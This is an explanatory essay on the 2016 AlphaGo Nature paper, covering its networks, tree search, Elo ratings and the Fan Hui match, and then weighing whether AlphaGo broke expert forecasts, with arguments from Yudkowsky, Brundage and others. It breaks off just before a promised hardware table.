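# The 2016 AlphaGo paper and what it did to AI forecasts

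## How AlphaGo worked and what the Nature paper reported

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google acquired in 2014, built it and described it in *Nature* in January 2016. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a head start, and according to the paper, people had thought this was at least a decade away.

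AlphaGo combines two older ideas, neither of which had been enough for Go by itself. One is search, which means trying out moves, replies and replies to those replies before choosing a move. The other is the neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples.

### Why search alone failed

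In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black goes first, so White gets points in compensation (7.5 in the games DeepMind ran). Strong players hold ranks in dan, with separate amateur and professional scales. When two players differ greatly in strength, the weaker one can get handicap stones, which are free moves at the start of the game.

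Nothing in Go is hidden or random, so in principle a computer could find the best move by working through every continuation. A game with b legal moves per turn and d turns has about b^d possible sequences of moves. Silver and colleagues put chess at about 35 moves per turn over 80 turns, which gives a number with 124 digits. For Go, about 250 moves per turn over 150 turns gives a number with 360 digits. Many of those sequences lead to the same position, but there are still far too many positions to search. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, computed the exact number of legal positions on the full board, which is about 2.08 × 10^170. Jasiek (2016) wrote the number out in decimal in *AlphaGo and the Standard Mistake in Research and Journalism*.

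Chess has the same problem on a smaller scale. Chess programs get around it by looking some moves ahead, scoring the position they reach, and using that score in place of the rest of the game. Adding up the pieces on each side gives a rough score. In Go, however, every stone is alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will live or die, perhaps fifty moves later. Keh-Hsun Chen, a computer scientist, wrote in the *ICGA Journal* (2002) that nobody had built a reasonably good scoring function for complex Go positions, and that chess-style look-ahead was therefore "powerless in Go".

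Müller's *Counting the Score* explains that a program that counts territory undervalues many good moves, because they add little territory or even seem to reduce it. A quiet defence against a threat the opponent has not yet made is one example. The program therefore plays greedily and overextends itself. It may find two corners safe when it examines them separately, even though one enemy move could threaten both. Müller also argued that a program should estimate its chance of winning instead of its expected margin, because a player who is ahead should take the safe move and a player who is behind should gamble.

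Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, offered a way around the scoring problem. The program evaluates a position by playing fast simulated games, called rollouts, from that position to the end and recording who wins, rather than by applying rules. A single rollout is nearly worthless as evidence, but the average of thousands is useful. The search uses these results to build a tree of possible moves, and it spends most of its effort on the moves that look good. *The grand challenge of computer Go* (Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues, 2012) describes how the method transformed a field in which classical search had failed for decades. By 2015 the two strongest commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, held 6-dan amateur ranks on KGS, an online Go server. But their rollouts had to be fast, so the simulated moves were mostly poor. AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks to suggest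 moves and help judge positions.

### Training the networks

The first network AlphaGo needed was a policy network, which takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind began with human games: 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by KGS players ranked 6 to 9 dan. The network has 13 layers, and its input is the board as a stack of 48 grids that record such things as the colour of each stone, how many empty points its group still has, and how recently a player placed it. Nearly all of this follows directly from the rules. The exception is a small hand-written search that works out "ladders", long forced chases across the board. For each position s and human move a, training shifted the weights σ in the direction that made the human's move more probable:

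Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂σ

Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). On a million positions not used in training, the best network predicted the human player's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best network from any other group.

Most accounts of AlphaGo cite the 57.0% figure, including DeepMind's own announcement, *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016). But the network that scored 57.0% was too slow to use. It was larger than the network in the match program, and it averaged its answer over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. The match network scored 55.4% and took 4.8 milliseconds. When Silver and colleagues put the slower network inside AlphaGo's search, it won 5% of games against the match version. Without search, where speed doesn't matter, the slower network won 69%.

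Because rollouts had to be even faster, the team trained a separate rollout policy, a simple formula over small patterns of stones. It matched the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds.

Matching human moves is a different goal from winning. The second stage therefore made a copy of the policy network and improved it by self-play, which means training a program on games it plays against itself or its earlier versions. Each opponent was a randomly chosen earlier version, so that the network did not become good at beating only its latest self. The result z was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the update to the weights ρ was the earlier rule multiplied by that result:

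Δρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

Training makes every move in a won game slightly more probable and every move in a lost game slightly less. This also reinforces blunders in games the network won, but over 1.28 million games (one day of training) such errors tend to cancel out. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without running any simulations, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network that learned only from human moves had won 11% against Pachi.

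The last component was the value network, which takes a board position and estimates who will win. Training uses positions from games with known results and reduces the squared difference between the network's estimates and those results. Training on the same set of human games did not work because positions from a single game are too similar. A 200-move game supplies 200 positions, each one stone different from the last, and all have the same result. A large network can get those results right by memorising the game, which doesn't help it judge new ones. Trained this way, the value network had a mean squared error of 0.19 on the games in its training set and 0.37 on games outside it.

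DeepMind addressed this by taking only one position from each game, which required generating 30 million games by self-play. For each game, the program picked a random turn, let the human-trained policy network play up to it, made one random legal move for variety, and then let the improved policy network finish the game. It kept only the position just after the random move, along with the final result. The error was 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set. Training error had risen, as one would expect once memorising stopped helping. Self-play games differ from human ones, so the test errors of 0.37 on human games and 0.234 on self-play games are not fully comparable. The gap between training and test error is better evidence, and it shrank from 0.18 to 0.008.

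The finished value network was more accurate than the average of 100 fast rollouts at every stage of the game. It was nearly as accurate as rollouts that used the improved policy network for every move, and it required 15,000 times less computation.

### The search

During a game, AlphaGo stores three numbers for each move in its tree. The prior is the probability from the policy network. The visit count is the number of simulations that have gone through the move. Q is the average result of those simulations, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win), so a Q of 0.10 amounts to a 55% chance of winning. One simulation has four steps:

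1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program goes down the tree, each time taking the move with the largest Q + u, where u is a bonus explained below.

2. Expansion. Once a move at the edge of the tree has had enough visits (the setting was 40, which the program adjusted as it ran), the program adds the resulting position to the tree, and the policy network supplies priors for the moves available there.

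3. Evaluation. The value network scores the position at the end of the path. The program also plays one rollout from there to the end of the game, and takes the average of the two results.

4. Backup. The program adds one visit to every move along the path and updates each Q to include the new result.

The bonus in the first step is

u = 5 × prior × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to the move)

where the total counts visits to all the moves available in that position. The bonus is large for moves the policy network likes and shrinks as a move collects visits. It also creeps up for neglected moves, because the total on top keeps growing. The constant 5 sets how much the program explores. An invented example with three moves and 100 visits shows the rule at work:

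| Move | Prior | Visits | Q | u | Q + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.10 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.02 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

For A the bonus is 5 × 0.5 × 10 / 80, or 0.31. B has the highest total, so the next simulation goes through B, even though the policy network gave A five times the probability. If B's average stayed at 0.20, four more visits would lower its score to just over 0.41, slightly below A's, and the search would return to A. C has the lowest Q and a very low probability from the policy network, but its total isn't far behind because it has had only two visits.

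Such close totals are typical, because whichever move leads gets the next visit and so loses some of its bonus. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) shows the scores converging as a search runs. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) offers a theoretical account of why the rule works. According to the paper, the shares of visits that moves receive in AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program with a similar search, approximate the shares that would maximize the expected result minus a penalty for straying from the policy network's priors. The penalty weakens as visits accumulate, so the program relies mostly on the network at first and mostly on the search results after many visits.

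When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because an average over few simulations can be high by luck. In the example that would be A. But the match version kept searching if the most visited move and the move with the highest Q were different, as they are here.

AlphaGo unexpectedly played better with priors from the original policy network, trained on human games, than with priors from the self-play network, even though the self-play network was much the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that human players consider a varied set of promising moves, which gives the search the alternatives it needs, while self-play training concentrates on a single best move. The self-play network's games were still used to train the value network.

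### The tournament and the Elo scale

DeepMind ran a tournament with about five seconds of computation per move. AlphaGo on a single machine (48 processors and 8 GPUs) lost one of 495 games against Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi and two other programs. With a handicap of four stones, it still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. The handicap was slightly smaller than usual because AlphaGo, playing White, kept the 7.5 compensation points that White normally gives up in handicap games. By the paper's reckoning, this made four stones worth three free moves instead of three and a half. A distributed version with 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs won every game against the other programs and 77% against single-machine AlphaGo.

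Silver and colleagues turned these results into Elo ratings. An Elo rating places players on a scale of strength where the gap between two of them gives the chance that one beats the other:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one in favor of the stronger player, as Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains. A lead of 230 points gives a 79% chance of winning, the figure that Silver and colleagues quote. However, the formula printed in their Methods has the exponential function exp where the 10 should be, and with exp a 230-point lead gives only 64%. The error seems to be only in the printed formula, not in the ratings. The distributed version of AlphaGo was rated 250 points above the single-machine version, which implies an 81% win rate in base 10 and 65% with exp. It won 77% of their games, with a 95%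 confidence interval of 70% to 82%, which includes the base-10 figure but not the exp one.

Single-machine AlphaGo came out at 2,890 and the distributed version at 3,140. Crazy Stone had 1,929, Zen 1,888 and Pachi 1,298.

### Which parts mattered

The paper's Extended Data include a second tournament between versions of AlphaGo with parts missing, all run on the same single machine. In versions without the policy network, a simpler pattern-based formula supplied the priors.

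| Parts in use | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts only | 1,457 |

Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating the most, by 813 points, compared with 713 for the rollouts and 474 for the value network. This is some evidence against the view that the value network, the most novel part, made the difference. With only a policy network added to the existing method of search and rollouts, the program was rated 2,416, nearly 500 points above Crazy Stone. But the version without rollouts was also rated above every rival program, so the value network could replace the technique that computer Go had relied on for a decade. Silver and colleagues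 interpreted the results as a sign that the two ways of judging a position make up for each other's weaknesses. The value network approximates the outcome of games between strong but slow players, while the rollouts play the position out exactly but with weaker moves.

The ratings are less precise than their four digits make them look. Given the 239-point gap between the second and third rows, the version with rollouts should win about 80% of games between the two, but it won 61%.

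### The match against Fan Hui

Fan Hui was a professional 2 dan who had won the previous three European championships. He played the distributed version of AlphaGo behind closed doors at DeepMind's London office from 5 to 9 October 2015. They played formal and informal games, two a day. Each player had an hour plus three 30-second periods in the formal games, and only the three 30-second periods in the informal ones. Fan chose the conditions, and both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal games 3–2.

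Toby Manning of the British Go Association refereed the match, and his game-by-game report in Diamond's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016) makes it look closer than the score. AlphaGo won a quiet first game by 2.5 points according to the paper and 1.5 according to Manning. The other four games ended in resignation. In the second, AlphaGo made an early mistake that Fan failed to punish. In the third, it gave away a very large corner for too little in return, and Manning calls one of its moves "particularly crass". Fan then overreached when he was close to winning, and was so upset that he had to go for a walk. In the fifth, he wasted a move at a critical moment. His explanation, in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, was that people get tired and feel pressure and so make very big mistakes, whereas the program was "very strong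 and stable, it seems like a wall".

Fan thought he would have done better with more time. Both of his wins came in the fast games, which is at most weak evidence against this because there were only two. Jon Diamond, the British Go Association's president, noticed that AlphaGo played conservatively when it was confident of being ahead and aggressively when it was behind. Müller had asked for this behaviour, and it follows from the training, in which a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty.

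AlphaGo's ratings of 2,890 and 3,140 depend on Fan's own rating and his games against the program. The team fixed the scale by setting his rating at 2,908, taken from a public ranking site, and only these ten games connected him to the programs, with the difference in time limits ignored. AlphaGo won eight of them. By the method the paper uses for its other confidence intervals, that result is consistent with a true winning rate of about 48% to 95%, or a lead over Fan of roughly zero to 500 points. The evidence that AlphaGo was far stronger than other programs was therefore overwhelming, but there was little evidence of where it stood among professionals.

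The paper's discussion nonetheless states that AlphaGo "plays at the level of the strongest human players". Fan was 2 dan, and professional ranks run up to 9 dan. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who reviewed the games for the British Go Association, thought the program seemed stronger than Fan but couldn't tell by how much, and doubted that it was ready for the world's best players. DeepMind had already arranged to test this in a match against Lee Sedol that March.

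## The case that AlphaGo broke the forecasts and was a warning

Many people who followed computer Go expected a program to beat a professional much later than October 2015. Some writers on AI risk argued that if specialists could be wrong by years about an imminent feat, in a game with clear rules and precise ratings, then confident claims that human-level AI is decades away deserve little trust. They also argued that if a fairly general learning method could master a game that supposedly needed human intuition, AI might master other skills earlier than expected too.

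### Forecasts that came out too late

The longest forecast dates from the summer of 1997, shortly after IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*, Johnson (1997) quoted the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut, who thought it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". Hut pointed out that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program within a few months of learning the game.

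David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, had a much better record as a forecaster. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, he recalls betting £500 in 1968 that he wouldn't lose a chess match to a computer within ten years, and winning. He later correctly predicted that a program would first beat a reigning world chess champion in 1997. After 1994 he told "anyone who would listen" that Go programs would reach world-champion level in about 2035.

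The other two forecasts are from 2014. Rémi Coulom, who invented Monte Carlo tree search, had just watched his program Crazy Stone beat a Japanese professional with a four-stone head start. Alan Levinovitz, reporting for *Wired*, asked him when a machine would win without a head start, and Coulom said it might take ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

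| Who | When | Feat | Forecast | Happened | Years too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1997 | Beating humans at Go | 2097 or later | March 2016 | 81 or more |
| Levy | After 1994 | World-champion level | About 2035 | March 2016 | 19 |
| Coulom | 2014 | Beating a professional without a handicap | About 2024 | October 2015 | 8 |
| Bostrom | 2014 | Beating the world champion | About 2024 | March 2016 | 8 |

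AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Lee was not ranked first in the world at the time, so a stricter reader could count from May 2017, when a later version beat the top-ranked Ke Jie. That would reduce each of the three errors measured from March 2016 by about a year. Coulom and Bostrom named the same year but forecast different feats. Coulom expected a program's first win over a professional without a handicap in about 2024, while Bostrom's rate of progress implied that programs would already have surpassed the champion by then.

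Hut was guessing from outside the field, and he hedged. Levy's error is more informative because he explained his reasoning. Strong Go players often can't say why one move is better than another, so he couldn't see how programmers would put that knowledge into a program. AlphaGo's policy network learned from records of strong players' moves, so nobody had to explain them. Levy wrote that he "was wrong", and said he hadn't foreseen that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, would take up the problem. The strongest version of the warning starts from Levy's mistake. Many people thought AI was far off for the same kind of reason, that nobody can write down how people do a task, and this was no longer a good reason now that machine learning could work without such an explanation.

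A show of hands in June 2012 is further, though weak, evidence that AlphaGo's success came sooner than people expected. The Association for Computing Machinery, which gives the Turing Award, was celebrating the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, and about 33 winners of the award were due to attend. A moderator asked the audience when computers would win at Go, working down in ten-year steps. One person chose less than ten years, and the room laughed. But Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, may have swayed the vote, because he had just told the audience that around 1980 everyone but him had been far too optimistic about chess. It was also unclear whether "fifty years" meant within fifty years or about fifty years from now, and many people never raised a hand.

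Other specialists described their expectations only after the news was out, so they may have misremembered them. Jon Diamond told Smithsonian magazine, in *Google’s New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*, that he hadn't expected this for another five to ten years. Cauwet and Teytaud wrote in *Human vs Machine* that people had generally expected it to take another ten years or so. A few forecasts made in advance were about right, but those that predicted too late a date seem to have been closer to the common view.

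### The sources for "at least a decade away"

For the "decade" remark, Silver and colleagues cited a book chapter by Jonathan Schaeffer (2000), a survey by Martin Müller (2002) and Levinovitz's *Wired* article (2014).

Schaeffer, who built the checkers program Chinook, was the most pessimistic of the three. In a 2001 magazine article that reuses parts of the chapter, he predicted that Go would "continue to taunt AI researchers for many decades to come". The abstract of Müller's survey, *Computer Go* (2002), calls the game "one of the biggest challenges faced by game programmers" but gives no date for when programs would meet it. Programs were weak at the time. *Computer Go Survey* (Müller, 2000), a web page that accompanies the article, lists a 1998 game in which the program Many Faces of Go received a handicap of 29 stones.

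Both publications were at least a decade old when AlphaGo played Fan Hui. Schaeffer's "many decades" had not yet passed, but he wrote that before Monte Carlo tree search existed, so it isn't evidence of what specialists believed in 2015. Both men had since worked on Fuego, a much stronger program. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, which they wrote with Akihiro Kishimoto in 2014, opens with Fuego outplaying a top professional in 2009 on a small 9 × 9 board.

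The remaining source, the *Wired* article, supports the claim only loosely. Coulom said "maybe" and added that he didn't like to make predictions. Levinovitz himself suspected that ten years was too optimistic, because programs had improved little over the previous year and might need another breakthrough as large as Monte Carlo tree search. He also mentioned that Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, had given a similar estimate in 2007, which would put the feat at around 2017. The evidence suggests that many specialists in 2014 and 2015 expected to wait five to ten years, so "at least a decade" is an overstatement.

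### Yudkowsky's post of 27 January 2016

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, responded on Facebook as soon as the result was public. People sometimes asked him for signs that AI would soon match human intelligence. He wrote that AlphaGo was such a sign, unlike Deep Blue's win or self-driving cars.

His first reason was that a neural method had performed far above trend at Go. He said he had named exactly this as a warning sign in private conversations, which would count in his favor, but nobody can check it. He also wrote that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, "as the authors observe". But Silver and colleagues reported what people had believed, not the trend, and those beliefs could have been wrong by a decade even if the programs had improved steadily.

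The ratings in the Nature paper give a rough check on whether AlphaGo broke from the trend. Single-machine AlphaGo was rated 961 Elo points above Crazy Stone, and according to the paper, 230 points are worth about one amateur dan. The gap is a little over four dan, or about four years of progress at the rate Bostrom gave. The distributed version was 1,211 points ahead, or about five years. Neither estimate is adjusted for AlphaGo's extra hardware. So there is a case for a real jump, but one about half the size Yudkowsky claimed.

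Yudkowsky then extended his argument from Go to the human brain. Chess-style search fails at Go, and people play it largely by intuition, which they can develop because the brain's way of learning works on many kinds of problem. DeepMind had earlier trained a single network design to play dozens of Atari video games. If similar methods could now acquire something like a Go master's intuition, he reasoned, perhaps "human neural intelligence is not that complicated" and current algorithms had already found some of its foundations. He said explicitly that deep learning itself might not get all the way to human-level intelligence, but he was alarmed by how easy the whole problem was starting to look.

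This is the most important step in the post, and the Nature paper supports only part of it. Without search, the policy network was about 400 Elo points weaker than Crazy Stone. It had learned a good deal of what people call intuition, but AlphaGo needed search to play like a professional. AlphaGo also needed far more practice than any person gets. Someone who played ten games a day for eighty years would finish about 290,000 games. DeepMind generated 30 million to train the value network, which is roughly a hundred such lifetimes. AlphaGo is good evidence that general learning methods can match the results of human intuition in Go, but much weaker evidence that they learn as efficiently as people do.

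The last step was the claim that AI progress can be sudden. Yudkowsky had long argued that an AI able to improve its own design could advance very suddenly. A common reply was that technology improves along smooth curves. He took AlphaGo as support for the view that new ideas can produce jumps "even for the non-recursive case", meaning while humans still do all the research. If that is right, sudden progress could come before any AI can improve itself. A single jump would refute the claim that progress is always smooth, but the doubt about the size of the break applies here too, because AlphaGo may not have been a jump.

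He also suggested that the next sign might be a similar jump in machine programming, to feats previously thought impossibly difficult for AI but still below human level.

### Yudkowsky on the Lee Sedol match

In March, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote about AlphaGo's games against Lee in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*. He drafted the post after the second game and published it during the third, when AlphaGo was winning.

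Until quite late in the early games, professional commentators thought that the position was even or that Lee was ahead. Yudkowsky suspected that Lee had been losing steadily from much earlier. AlphaGo ignores the margin of victory, so it doesn't build the visible lead in territory that people expect from a stronger player. He thought AlphaGo probably had no model of its human opponent and wasn't hiding anything. Even so, he said the games accidentally illustrated the general danger that people facing a smarter opponent may not notice anything is wrong until they have lost.

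Yudkowsky also stressed how fast AI was progressing. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky joked that Mars had gone from its first human landing to overpopulation in only five months. He argued that AI passes quickly through the narrow range of human ability, so a close match was unlikely, and said a 3–2 result would surprise him most.

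A third argument drew on Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson had expected AI developers to trade specialized parts with one another, which would spread progress across many firms. DeepMind had instead overtaken the companies that sold Go programs, without buying anything from them. This fits Yudkowsky's view better, although DeepMind took Monte Carlo tree search from published work. Facebook was also working on Go, and hours before DeepMind's announcement it said that its own program was "getting close" to beating human champions, Smithsonian magazine reported.

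Lee then won the fourth game after AlphaGo played a series of strange, losing moves. Yudkowsky added a note that this "at least partially invalidated" his post. He had written that people who thought they could see AlphaGo's mistakes were probably wrong, but some of its bad-looking moves had turned out to be bad. He now described AlphaGo as "superhuman with bugs" and admitted that people might be able to find and exploit such flaws for longer than he had thought.

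### Why no event will serve as an alarm

By 2017 Yudkowsky had begun to present AlphaGo more cautiously. In an essay that October, he argued that there will never be a "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of things people can.

The comparison comes from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky attributed this to people looking to one another to see whether alarm is acceptable, and seeing only calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it works because everyone hears it and nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argued that signs of approaching AGI will always be like the smoke.

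AlphaGo is one of Yudkowsky's examples. He wrote that people had previously named Go as something we would see shortly before the end. He didn't say who, but the *New York Times* had come close in 1997, when it called a computer victory over a Go champion a sign that AI was becoming as good as real intelligence. Yudkowsky still thought AlphaGo was more informative about the generality of current methods than Deep Blue had been. If we could observe a thousand Earths, he wrote, we might find that AGI reliably follows within ten years of a computer Go champion. "But I don't actually know that. Neither do you." Anyone could reply that Go had merely turned out to be easier than it looked, as people had said of chess. The essay's claim about AlphaGo is therefore weaker than the 2016 post's and easier to defend.

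Yudkowsky also argued that people who confidently say "decades away" feel the same whether they are right or wrong. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Coulom's "maybe ten years" fits the pattern, since he said it about 19 months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, and few people knew more about the subject. But Yudkowsky chose cases where the forecast failed, and experts also predict advances too early, as Thompson's story about chess shows.

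A forecast like Coulom's can also be reasonable and still miss badly. Suppose a feat depends on a single breakthrough that is equally likely to come in any month, with an average wait of ten years. The right estimate is then "ten years" every month until the breakthrough arrives. The chance that it arrives within 19 months is 1 − e^(−19/120), or about 15%. On these assumptions, one early arrival is only a mild surprise and is weak evidence that the forecaster was biased. But the assumptions also support Yudkowsky's practical advice, because someone who waits for the estimate to shrink before preparing will get no warning.

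### AlphaGo in later arguments about risk

In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander used the history of Go programs to suggest that AI could pass from below human level to far above it with little warning. In 1997, he wrote, the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016 one beat Lee Sedol, so Go programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to "overwhelming world champion" in six months.

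Each of these facts is correct, but readers have objected that the summary leaves out the years from 2011 to 2015, when programs played at the level of strong amateurs. Zen held a 5-dan amateur rank by about 2011, which is better than the vast majority of players. Crazy Stone beat professionals with four-stone handicaps in 2013 and 2014. With those years included, the record shows a long period of improvement that sped up sharply at the end. The six-month figure also depends partly on scheduling. It runs from the last month before any program had beaten a professional without a handicap to the second match that DeepMind arranged, and nobody knows how AlphaGo would have done against professionals earlier in 2015. There was still a jump, but the objection weakens the claim that it came without warning.

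People still cite AlphaGo in arguments about AI risk, sometimes more for its method than for the surprise it caused. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a company whose AI systems improve rapidly and, in one of its two endings, take over the world. Part of the improvement comes from a loop in which a system uses extra computation to find better answers, then trains on them so that it can later produce similar answers with less computation. The scenario cites AlphaGo as an earlier success of this technique. The description fits AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor, better than the program in the Nature paper. AlphaGo Zero trained its network to predict the moves that its own search preferred. The 2016 program did not use search in the self-play games that trained its networks, so the networks did not learn from search results.

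## The case that AlphaGo was foreseeable and narrow

Nobody had surveyed specialists systematically before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. Silver and Hassabis announced that experts had expected such a win to take at least ten more years, but this claim rested on little more than a few remarks and some old articles. Miles Brundage, who researches AI progress and policy, made this objection a month later in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), shortly before the Lee Sedol match. He thought AlphaGo was impressive but less sudden than people made out. He argued that some forecasts had been close, and that DeepMind had put far more hardware and people into Go than anyone before it. Other critics argued that even a real jump at Go is weak evidence of progress in AI generally, because Go is one narrow task.

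### Forecasts that came close

Brundage's best example is Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer who extended the trend in program strength as of 2011 and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years. Brundage counted this as one year off. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to May 2017, which makes the prediction two years off. Either way, it was much closer than Coulom's or Bostrom's. But Brundage admitted that progress slowed after 2011, and that Yamashita would probably have picked a later date if he had redone the calculation in 2015.

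Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, told Brundage at a 2015 conference that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Brundage also cites Alex Champandard's recollection that game-AI experts, meeting about a year before the match, generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone else could speed up progress in Go. Both reports became public only after AlphaGo's win, so they have the same weakness as Yudkowsky's private warning sign.

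In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), the Deep Blue engineer Feng-Hsiung Hsu wrote that a Go machine of world-champion level "can be built within 10 years". He planned to use the brute-force search that had worked in chess. Pruning, which skips moves that cannot change the result, would cut the effective number of choices per turn from about 200 to about 4. Hsu thought one modern chip could be 100 times as fast as all of Deep Blue. Linking 480 such chips would multiply the speed by another 100, and ten years of progress in chipmaking would multiply it by 100 again, making the machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

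Hsu got the date right, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol within nine years and Ke Jie within ten, but he was wrong about the method. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Hsu's success is therefore weak evidence that AlphaGo was foreseeable.

Jonathan Schaeffer's change of mind is evidence of what specialists believed before AlphaGo. Around 2004 he did not expect to live to see a program defeat the top Go players. By 2014, according to a note to his IEEE Spectrum article, he thought it could well happen before long. He and his co-authors acknowledged that progress had slowed, but they expected programs to match the best humans eventually.

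Brundage's general advice was to trust extrapolations over gut feelings, because research on technology forecasting favors explicit models. He added that the few extrapolations for Go "weren't that far off". That is too generous, because Bostrom's forecast of about 2024 was also an extrapolation, from one dan a year, and one from 2008 was much further off. That August the program MoGo, running on an 800-core supercomputer, beat the professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap. Bob Hearn, who was in the audience, wrote in a post in Boylston Chess Club's *Computer beats pro at US Go Congress* (2008) that human superiority might not last if computers kept getting faster. But Hearn seems to have calculated that this would take 32 years, until about 2040. He thought better algorithms might take a decade off that. Someone replied that MoGo was far from optimal and that new methods would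 appear within ten years, as they did.

Two calculations were accurate to within a couple of years, and two were off by eight years or more. The calculations assumed different things would keep improving, and nobody could have known in advance which assumption to trust.

Brundage's own record gives his advice some support. In January 2018 he scored the forecasts he had made a year earlier. His Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, was 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by always answering 50%. He did better when he could extend a numerical trend and worse when he relied on a few optimistic experts. For example, he correctly predicted that the best median score on Atari games would be 300% to 500% of a human tester's by the end of 2017. But the system that reached 434% used far more computation than earlier ones, and the best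 he knew of with resources comparable to theirs reached 223%. The trend held because of the extra computation, and he had made much the same point about AlphaGo.

### The signs of 2014 and 2015

By the end of 2014, there was public evidence that neural networks could play Go. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained an eight-layer network to predict the moves of human professionals. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it won 86% of its games against GNU Go, an older program that used search, without doing any search itself. That December, *MIT Technology Review* ran an article predicting that neural networks would beat the top human players.

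DeepMind was openly working on the problem too. The earlier network that had won 11% of its games against Pachi came from a 2015 conference paper by Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver, all of whom later worked on AlphaGo. An attentive reader could have known that a well-funded laboratory already had a network that could win some games against a serious program without looking ahead. The remaining step was to combine such a network with Monte Carlo tree search.

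Other teams were trying that combination. One or two researchers at Facebook built a program called darkforest, and the version with tree search reached a solid 5 dan on KGS, two or three dan higher than a few months before. Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, briefly held a 7-dan rank in January 2016, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. Brundage concluded that deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) was already improving Go programs quickly, and that this reduces AlphaGo's lead somewhat but does not eliminate it.

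In *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, the Go programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto describes progress that began with Monte Carlo tree search in 2006 and did not slow down afterward. But Schaeffer and others writing in 2014 reported a slowdown. The fast progress that makes AlphaGo look foreseeable came mostly in the last year or so, and Zen19X reached 7 dan only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui in private. These programs were also still well short of professional strength. According to University of Alberta course notes, before AlphaGo, top professionals beat the top programs even after giving them three handicap stones.

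### How much was hardware, data and people?

Brundage's most testable claim is about hardware. Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors and no GPUs, while the largest AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs. He thought these should count as separate records, one for small teams with modest computers and one for a large team with a huge cluster. He also noted that AlphaGo with a single GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone.

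Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo's rating on different hardware. The last two columns below give its lead over Crazy Stone in Elo points and in amateur dan, converted at the paper's figure of about 230 points per dan.

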